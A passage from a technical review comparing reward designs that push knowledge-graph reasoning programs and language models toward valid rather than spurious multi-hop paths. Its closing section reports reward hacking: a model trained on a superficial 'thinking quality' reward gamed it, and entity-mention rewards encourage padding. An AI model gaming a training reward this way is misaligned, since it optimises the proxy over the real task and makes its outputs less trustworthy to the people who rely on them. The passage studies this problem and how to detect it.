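GCR also learns from shortest paths. Its developers turned 2,826 training questions from WebQSP into 28,307 examples, one for each shortest path from a question's entity to an answer. The constraint guarantees that the links are real, but training still favours the shortest route. For the Gregory question, the two-link limit would also exclude the valid path. The trie would contain the direct link to "saint" but not the three-link chain through Vrtanes and Husik, so GCR could write only the spurious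 path of the two. Raising the limit to three or four links lowered performance on WebQSP, where no question needs the extra links. On ComplexWebQuestions, GCR's F1 was 62.4 for two-link questions and 43.8 for those that need three or more, which was still 6 points better than RoG.

### Sources and confidence

GCR treats every link in the graph as true. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that false facts will sometimes get through. They suggest checking links against other graphs, web pages and documents, but did not test this.

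In principle, a path search could easily account for how reliable each link is. If a link is true with probability $p$, a developer can set its length to $-\log p$. Assuming that errors are independent, the shortest path is then the one most likely to contain no false link. A path of three links with $p = 0.95$ each would be much shorter than a direct link with $p = 0.3$. Wikidata already lets editors attach sources to individual facts, although someone would have to turn those into probabilities. But this method works only against false links. Gregory's status as a saint is well documented, so his direct link would be among the shortest in the graph.

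### Six paths to Norway

An invented example shows how much these restrictions can differ in which paths they allow. The question is "In which country was Ada's mother born?" Ada's mother is Berit, who was born in Bergen, so the answer is Norway. The graph also contains two false links. One records Norway itself as Ada's mother, and the other records her aunt Solveig, who was born in Oslo, as her mother. Kari, who was born in Bergen, is connected to Ada only in that both are teachers.

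The table's hub penalty is the sum of $\ln(1 + \deg(e))$ over the intermediate entities. Berit and Solveig have 6 links each, Kari has 7, Bergen has 5,000, Oslo has 20,000 and "teacher" has 50,000. The mined rules include "people are usually citizens of the country where their mother was born", read in reverse. The only expert rule is to follow "mother", "place of birth" and "country".

| Path from Ada to Norway | Hub penalty | Type check | Mined rules | Expert rule | Links must exist |
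|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother Berit, born in Bergen | 10.5 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ada's own citizenship | 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Norway as her mother | 0 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Fellow teacher Kari, born in Bergen | 21.4 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| "Mother" Kari, a link that a language model invents | 10.6 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
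| "Mother" Solveig, born in Oslo | 11.8 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

With the hub penalty, the path through the other teacher ranks last, but the penalty adds nothing to the two direct links, both of which are spurious. The valid path is heavily penalized because it has to pass through a city. If the system also had GCR's limit of two links per path, only the two direct links would remain.

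If paths must use existing links and follow the expert rule, the paths through Berit and Solveig remain. An ontology that allows each person only one mother would reveal an error, since Ada has three in the graph. The type check would rule out Norway, but choosing between Berit and Solveig would require evidence about the links, such as a birth record.

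## Rewards that judge the path as well as the answer

An expert rule such as "mother, place of birth, country" covers one kind of question, and nobody can write a rule for every question. Many researchers have instead changed the training so that a program learns to prefer valid paths. Some change only which paths the program tries, while others add a reward term that depends on the path.

### Hiding links and crediting missing facts

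MultiHop, the 2018 program by Lin and colleagues, uses action dropout, which means that it hides some links at random during training. At each step, the program picks move $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, m_a + \epsilon,$$

where $m_a$ is 0 with probability $\alpha$ and 1 otherwise. If $m_a$ is 0 for every link, the tiny constant $\epsilon$ makes the program pick one at random.

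Suppose a policy at Gregory's node follows "canonization status" 95% of the time, "child" 4% of the time and one other link 1% of the time. If $\alpha$ is one half, the direct link to "saint" disappears half the time, and "child" then gets most of the remaining probability whenever it is visible. The policy therefore tries "child" in about 28% of its walks instead of 4%. This gives the chain through Vrtanes and Husik more chances to earn a reward before the direct link takes nearly all the probability. Both walks still earn 1, so the chain gains no other advantage.

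MultiHop also has a soft reward for answers that may be true but are missing from the graph. If $R_b$ is the usual endpoint reward of 1 or 0, the program earns

$$R = R_b + (1 - R_b)\, f(e_s, r_q, e_T),$$

where $f$ is a plausibility score between 0 and 1 for the claim that the final entity $e_T$ answers the query. The score comes from a separate vector-based model.

Lin's group removed each feature in turn. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank on validation queries, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, multiplied by 100:

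| Graph | Both features | No soft reward | No action dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 73.0 | 67.7 | 61.3 |
| Kinship | 75.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| FB15k-237 | 38.2 | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| WN18RR | 43.8 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| NELL-995 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 |

Action dropout helped on every graph. The soft reward clearly helped on three but hurt performance on WN18RR, where Lin and colleagues suspect the plausibility model added more noise than information.

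These scores measure answers, and the evidence on paths is less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues later compared MultiHop with MINERVA, which has neither feature. On FB15k-237, MultiHop ranked the correct answer first for 32.7% of queries and MINERVA for 26.0%, but MultiHop's paths scored 50.6 out of 100 for reasonableness and MINERVA's 57.5. MultiHop's paths also scored lower on three of the other four graphs. The human raters in the study by Lv and colleagues scored MultiHop's paths slightly higher, so the two features may have had little effect on paths.

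Lin and colleagues describe the soft reward as reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide learning. They cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on when such additions leave the best policy unchanged. The standard condition is that the extra reward for each move equals the change in some potential $\Phi$, a number attached to each situation. Without discounting, the extra rewards over a walk of $T$ steps then add up to

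$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 wherever a walk ends, the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum is the same for every walk from the same start, so the additions can't change which policy is best.

The soft reward doesn't meet this condition, because its total depends on where the walk ends. Suppose one relation path reaches a recorded answer for 50% of queries and otherwise ends at entities with a plausibility of 0.1, so it earns 0.55 on average. Another path reaches a recorded answer for only 40% of queries but otherwise ends at entities with a plausibility of 0.6, so it earns 0.76. The soft reward therefore ranks the second path above the first, reversing the endpoint reward's ranking. Lin's group wanted this kind of change, since the endpoint reward wrongly treats missing facts as false.

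Even a reward that met the condition would not help against spurious paths. Two paths to the same answer get the same endpoint reward, and shaping that preserves the ranking of all policies keeps them tied. The soft reward also keeps them tied, because it depends only on the final entity.

### Rewarding reliable paths

Jiang and colleagues broke the tie by putting Path Spuriousness, their measure of how often a path's variants miss the answer, into the reward. For each walk, their program averages the soft reward over all variants of the path, including the path itself, which gives a reasonableness score $R_r$. If $R_s$ is the soft reward for the walk's own endpoint, the two versions of the new reward are

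$$R_{\min} = \min(R_s, R_r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \alpha R_r + (1-\alpha) R_s.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight that shrinks during training, so the program learns to find reliable paths first and concentrates on correct answers later.

In the earlier example of Tom, who studied at MIT, three paths reach the right answer. If wrong endpoints have a plausibility of 0, the minimum gives a reward of 1 for the path through his teacher, 1/2 for the path through his friend and 1/3 for the path through his country of birth. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weighted sum gives 1, 0.75 and 0.67, so it penalizes the last two paths much less.

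The table gives the share of test queries with the correct answer ranked first, followed by the path score (100 minus the average Path Spuriousness in percent):

| Graph | MultiHop | Minimum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 90.5%, 65.3 | 89.1%, 87.3 | 90.5%, 71.3 |
| Kinship | 78.8%, 48.4 | 76.2%, 74.4 | 79.1%, 53.7 |
| FB15k-237 | 32.7%, 50.6 | 30.9%, 64.1 | 32.5%, 58.4 |
| WN18RR | 41.2%, 73.9 | 42.1%, 81.9 | 43.4%, 81.4 |
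| NELL-995 | 65.0%, 79.1 | 65.7%, 81.5 | 63.8%, 78.1 |

The minimum raised path scores by 22 points on UMLS and 26 on Kinship, and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on each. On WN18RR, both rewards improved accuracy and path scores. Jiang and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses on the other datasets to exceptions that no reasonable path gets right. For example, "metals are solid" is a good rule that fails for mercury.

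However, the path score is almost the same quantity that the program was trained to increase, so some improvement was likely, and nobody rated these paths by hand. The published examples from UMLS are mixed. In one, the query is what a cell component is a conceptual part of, and the answer is "body system". MultiHop reached it through a space adjacent to the component, while the new program took a clearly better path through the cell that contains the component. In another example, the new program concluded that diagnostic reagents interact with chemicals because reagents interact with hazardous substances, which in turn interact with chemicals. That path scored 0.99 out of 1, but the inference is invalid, just as a customer who deals with a shopkeeper doesn't necessarily deal with the shopkeeper's supplier. The correct answer also fell five places in the program's ranking.

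The training curves are more informative, because they fit the prediction that optimising for answers drives out valid paths. MultiHop's accuracy rose early in training while its path score fell, most clearly on UMLS and Kinship. With either of the new rewards, the path score started higher and at first held steady or rose along with accuracy. With the weighted sum, it later declined slowly as the weight moved towards correct answers. Part of MultiHop's decline could instead have come from learning to answer harder queries, because its average path score may then have included queries for which the graph has no reliable path.

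Neither reward would help with the Gregory question. The direct link to "saint" has the best possible Path Spuriousness, 0, so it gets the maximum reward of 1 and the valid chain can at best tie with it. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the number of variants can grow exponentially with path length. Training took 20 hours on FB15k-237 and at most 10 hours on the other graphs.

### Matching a path from the graph

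When a language model writes out its reasoning, a training program can compare the text with a known path. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, get known paths by working backwards. They take paths of one to three links from a medical graph and have a language model write a multiple-choice question for each one. They train their own model on 19,660 worked examples and then use reinforcement learning on 5,000 further questions. A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −1. The reasoning earns an additional

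$$\min(1.2\,c + 0.3\,h,\; 1.5),$$

where $c$ is the share of the path's entities that it mentions and $h$ is 1 if it mentions at least two of them. Repetitive text earns less.

Two other systems vary this idea. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds a path bonus of $\min(0.8c + 0.3h,\; 0.8)$ only when the answer is correct. In *Explore-on-Graph*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) check relations as well as entities. Their reward is the answer's F1 score plus a weight $\alpha$ times the share of required triples whose head, relation and tail all appear somewhere in the reasoning. They add this second term whether or not the answer is right.

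The table shows the reward each system would give to four responses to the Gregory question, ignoring penalties for length and repetition. The required path has four entities: Gregory, Vrtanes, Husik and "saint".

| Response | Medical model | Neuroscience model | Triple matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saint", with no reasoning | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Saint", because Gregory is a saint | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
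| "Saint", through Vrtanes and Husik | 1.6 | 1.8 | $1+\alpha$ |
| A wrong answer that mentions the whole path | 0.5 | −1 | $\alpha$ |

All three rewards score the valid chain higher than the direct link, unlike an endpoint reward or Path Spuriousness. But counting entities gives the direct link substantial credit, because Gregory and "saint" are half of the entities on the path. In the neuroscience version, the two scores differ by only 0.1, because the valid chain reaches the cap on the bonus. The medical version also scores a wrong answer that mentions the whole path higher than a correct answer with no reasoning. Withholding the bonus from wrong answers prevents this.

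None of these rewards checks whether the text relates the entities correctly. The sentence "Vrtanes was not Gregory's child" would earn full credit for the triple it contradicts. The trained neuroscience model sometimes names the right entities but gives the wrong relation, such as "inhibits" where "modulates" is correct. Its developers blame relation names with overlapping meanings, but a bonus that counts only entities does not reward the model for getting the relation right.

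A recorded path can also be a poor standard. One of Kansal and Jha's test questions is about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who may need a drug to rebuild muscle. The recorded path runs from the cancer through brain tumours, the drug hydroxycarbamide and pregnancy to the steroid oxandrolone. The model answered correctly by noting that such steroids can cause birth defects. In training, the reward would have penalised it for leaving out brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, which have no bearing on the question.

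Kansal and Jha compared several rewards using a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 70.9% |
| Plus a reward for answers (0.1 or −1) | 79.5% |
| Plus a reward for paths | 79.3% |
| Plus rewards for paths and answers (0.1 or −1) | 82.2% |
| Plus rewards for paths and answers (1 or 0) | 68.0% |

The last row casts doubt on the 2.7 points that the path reward appears to add to the answer reward alone. Kansal and Jha train with GRPO and only two attempts per question. GRPO scales each attempt's score by the spread within its group, so with two attempts, only which one scored higher matters. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1.1 with one answer reward and 1 with the other, so the two combined rewards should nearly always rank the attempts the same way. Yet the results differ by 14 points. Unless the runs differed in some other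 way, this suggests that chance variation between runs could account for the 2.7 points.

The neuroscience model's accuracy on questions with three to five links rose from 87.3% to 89.5% with reinforcement learning, but its developers didn't test the path bonus separately. They present one written answer as an example of the model following the recorded path from local interneurons to the cerebellum, but the printed reasoning mentions neither and reaches the answer mostly by ruling out the other options.

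Yan and colleagues tested the path reward separately. Removing it lowered F1 from 81.3 to 77.3 on WebQSP and from 73.9 to 70.8 on ComplexWebQuestions. The reward also raised the share of required triples that the model found on ComplexWebQuestions, from 68.9% to 72.3%. The questions didn't come with paths, so the researchers searched for all connections between each question's entities and the answer and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Checking for whole triples is stricter than counting entities, which may be one reason the benefit was clearer.

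Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, also reward both the answer and the path, but first they look for single facts that the model still gets wrong, retrain it on those facts, and remove unreliable triples from the graph. After these repairs, reinforcement learning brought larger and more stable gains on questions with three to five links than it did without them.

### Learning a reward from answers

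*Reward on Path* uses neither known paths nor a language model to judge paths. It trains a small scoring model, with half a million trainable parameters, on questions and their answers, then uses that model to train a program that generates relation paths. The scoring model takes the question and the names of the relations on a path as input and outputs a score $s_z$ for the path.

For each entity in a question, the developers collect all the paths that reach an answer within two links on WebQSP or three on ComplexWebQuestions, plus a random sample of paths that don't. All the paths that reach the same answer $a$ form a "bag" $B_a$. Training asks for the bag as a whole to score well:

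$$\hat{y}_a = \sum_{z \in B_a} \omega_z\, \sigma(s_z), \qquad \omega_z = \frac{e^{s_z}}{\sum_{z' \in B_a} e^{s_{z'}}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and the weights $\omega_z$ are largest for the highest-scoring paths. A bag can therefore score highly even if only one of its paths does.

Each path also has an impurity $\xi_z$, the share of the entities it leads to that are not answers. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, combines the two parts:

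$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \log \hat{y}_a \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \xi_z \log\left(1 - \sigma(s_z)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers that have a bag and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of all collected paths.

Suppose the bag for the Gregory question contains only the direct link and the three-link chain. If the chain scores 3 and the direct link scores −3, then $\hat{y}_a$ is about 0.95 and the bag's loss is 0.05. A method that treated every path that reaches the answer as a correct example would add a loss of about 3 for the direct link's low score, which would push that score back up.

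Nothing in this one question tells the model which of the two should score higher, because both have an impurity of 0. In fact, the bag reinforces early luck. The push that it gives to a path's score is proportional to

$$\omega_z\left(\sigma(s_z) - \hat{y}_a\right) + \omega_z\, \sigma(s_z)\left(1 - \sigma(s_z)\right),$$

and the first term has the same form as the softmax policy gradient, which strengthens whatever is already ahead.

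The information has to come from other questions. In 400 of the 1,000 questions about grandchildren in the earlier example, the grandparent has a different status, so the direct link leads only to a wrong answer. Its impurity on those questions is 1, and its score falls. In the other 600, the valid chain can satisfy the bag by itself, so the direct link's score doesn't need to rise again. This works only if the training set has enough similar questions on which the spurious path fails.

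Impurity can also count against valid paths. To find a producer's first wife, a program has to look up all of the producer's spouses. If there are two, the path has an impurity of one half, even though a later step can pick out the right one.

The scoring model then stays fixed while the developers train the path generator in two stages. In the first, the generator learns to write each answer-reaching path with a probability proportional to $e^{s_z}$. If the chain scores 3 and the direct link −3, the generator would write the chain 99.8% of the time, compared with 50% if both paths were weighted equally. In the second stage, the generator writes eight paths per question, and GRPO rewards each one with $\sigma(s_z)$ if it reaches an answer and 0 otherwise, so the chain would earn 0.95 and the direct link 0.05.

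To test the scores, the developers sampled 200 training questions per dataset that had more than one answer-reaching path. The table shows how often each method ranked the path from the question's annotated query first:

| Method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between question and path | 56.9% | 29.3% |
| Overlap between the path's endpoints and the answers | 71.3% | 22.2% |
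| Every answer-reaching path as a correct example | 55.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| Learned reward | 90.2% | 71.8% |

The learned reward did almost as well on development questions, with 88.3% and 70.3%, so memorising the training questions doesn't explain the result. The scoring may somewhat underestimate GPT-4o, because it gives no credit for an equally valid path that differs from the annotated one. The low scores for answer overlap show that the endpoints reveal little about the path on harder questions.

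The reward also improved other retrievers. Replacing RoG's shortest-path labels raised its F1 from 67.0 to 72.4 on WebQSP and from 53.6 to 57.7 on ComplexWebQuestions, but SubgraphRAG gained only 2.1 and 1.3 points. SubgraphRAG kept its original shortest-path labels and the reward only reweighted them, so the reward could not add valid paths longer than the shortest one.

When the developers removed the question from the scoring model's input, the full system's F1 fell by 19 points on WebQSP and 16 on ComplexWebQuestions. This fits the view that a path is valid or spurious only in relation to a question. Better path selection still leaves many errors. For about 13% of all questions in WebQSP and 22% in ComplexWebQuestions, the answer was at least partly wrong and none of the generated paths matched the annotated one. For slightly larger shares, the right path was among those generated, but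 the language model didn't give the complete answer.

### Paying a language model to filter paths

The more obvious approach is to have a language model read the candidate paths and discard the spurious ones. RAPL, a retriever from 2025, uses GPT-4o to do this before training. ReG, the method of Zou and colleagues, also trains on evidence that a language model has selected. *Reward on Path* compares their published F1 scores with its own:

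| Method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 80.7 | 58.8 |
| ReG | 78.8 | 62.5 |
| Learned reward | 81.9 | 62.8 |

The learned reward is ahead of each rival on both datasets, but it leads ReG by only 0.3 points on the harder one. However, RAPL found at least one correct answer for 93.3% of WebQSP questions, compared with 91.0% for the learned reward. These systems differ in much more than their labels, so the table can't show which labels are best.

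Language models can choose a path that skips part of the question. In the earlier question about a newspaper's region, RAPL's top-ranked path skipped the region. As training went on, the learned reward came to score the path through the region higher.

Cost is a weaker argument against filtering than *Reward on Path* suggests. RAPL needs one GPT-4o call per training question. *Reward on Path* estimates that this takes about 6 million tokens for WebQSP and 93 million for ComplexWebQuestions, or $22 and $318 at September 2026 prices. Most research groups could afford this, though the cost would grow with millions of questions or repeated changes to the graph.

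### New proxies and how programs exploit them

All of these rewards are still proxies for a valid path, so a model could learn to exploit them too, and there is some evidence that this happens. Kansal and Jha also tried a "thinking quality" reward, half of which depended on whether the reasoning was longer than 20 characters. The rest came from words such as "therefore" and from numbered lists. They report that this reward often led to reward hacking. When they combined it with their other rewards, accuracy fell to 55.2%, below the 70.9% the model had achieved before reinforcement learning.

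Rewards for mentioning entities encourage padding, because a longer text will mention more of them by chance. The neuroscience model's developers call this a common failure and subtract up to 1 point for excessive length. Yan's group saw no sign of it, and their path reward shortened responses by 26% on ComplexWebQuestions and 8% on WebQSP. But answers got worse when they gave the path reward too much weight, as one would expect from over-optimising a useful but imperfect proxy.

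*Reward on Path* offers the most careful comparison, because its developers varied the reward in each training stage. The table gives the F1 of the final answers:

| First stage | Second stage | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Learned reward | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| Learned reward | None | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| Learned reward | Reaching an answer | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| Learned reward | Overlap with the answers | 80.9 | 60.4 |
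| All answer-reaching paths equal | Reaching an answer | 77.8 | 59.5 |
| None | Learned reward | 44.9 | 37.2 |

After the first stage, more training on the learned reward helped, while more training on answers brought no real benefit and slightly lowered F1 on ComplexWebQuestions. The differences are small, and F1 on WebQSP varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, but they suggest that the learned reward is a better proxy than either answer-based reward, at least at this amount of training.

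The generator also has fewer ways to exploit its reward than a model that writes free text. It can output only a sequence of relations, and it is rewarded only if that sequence exists in the graph and reaches a correct answer, so padding wouldn't help. It could still drift towards spurious paths that the fixed scoring model overrates. The developers report only the results at the end of training, but they could detect this drift by tracking the learned reward and the share of paths that match the annotated queries throughout the second stage. If the reward kept rising while that share fell, the generator would be exploiting the scoring model.

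Even a model that scored relation paths perfectly would miss false links. In the example about Ada's mother, the path through Berit and the false one through her aunt Solveig have the same relations: "mother", "place of birth" and "country". The scoring model receives only the question and the relation names, so it gives both paths the same score.
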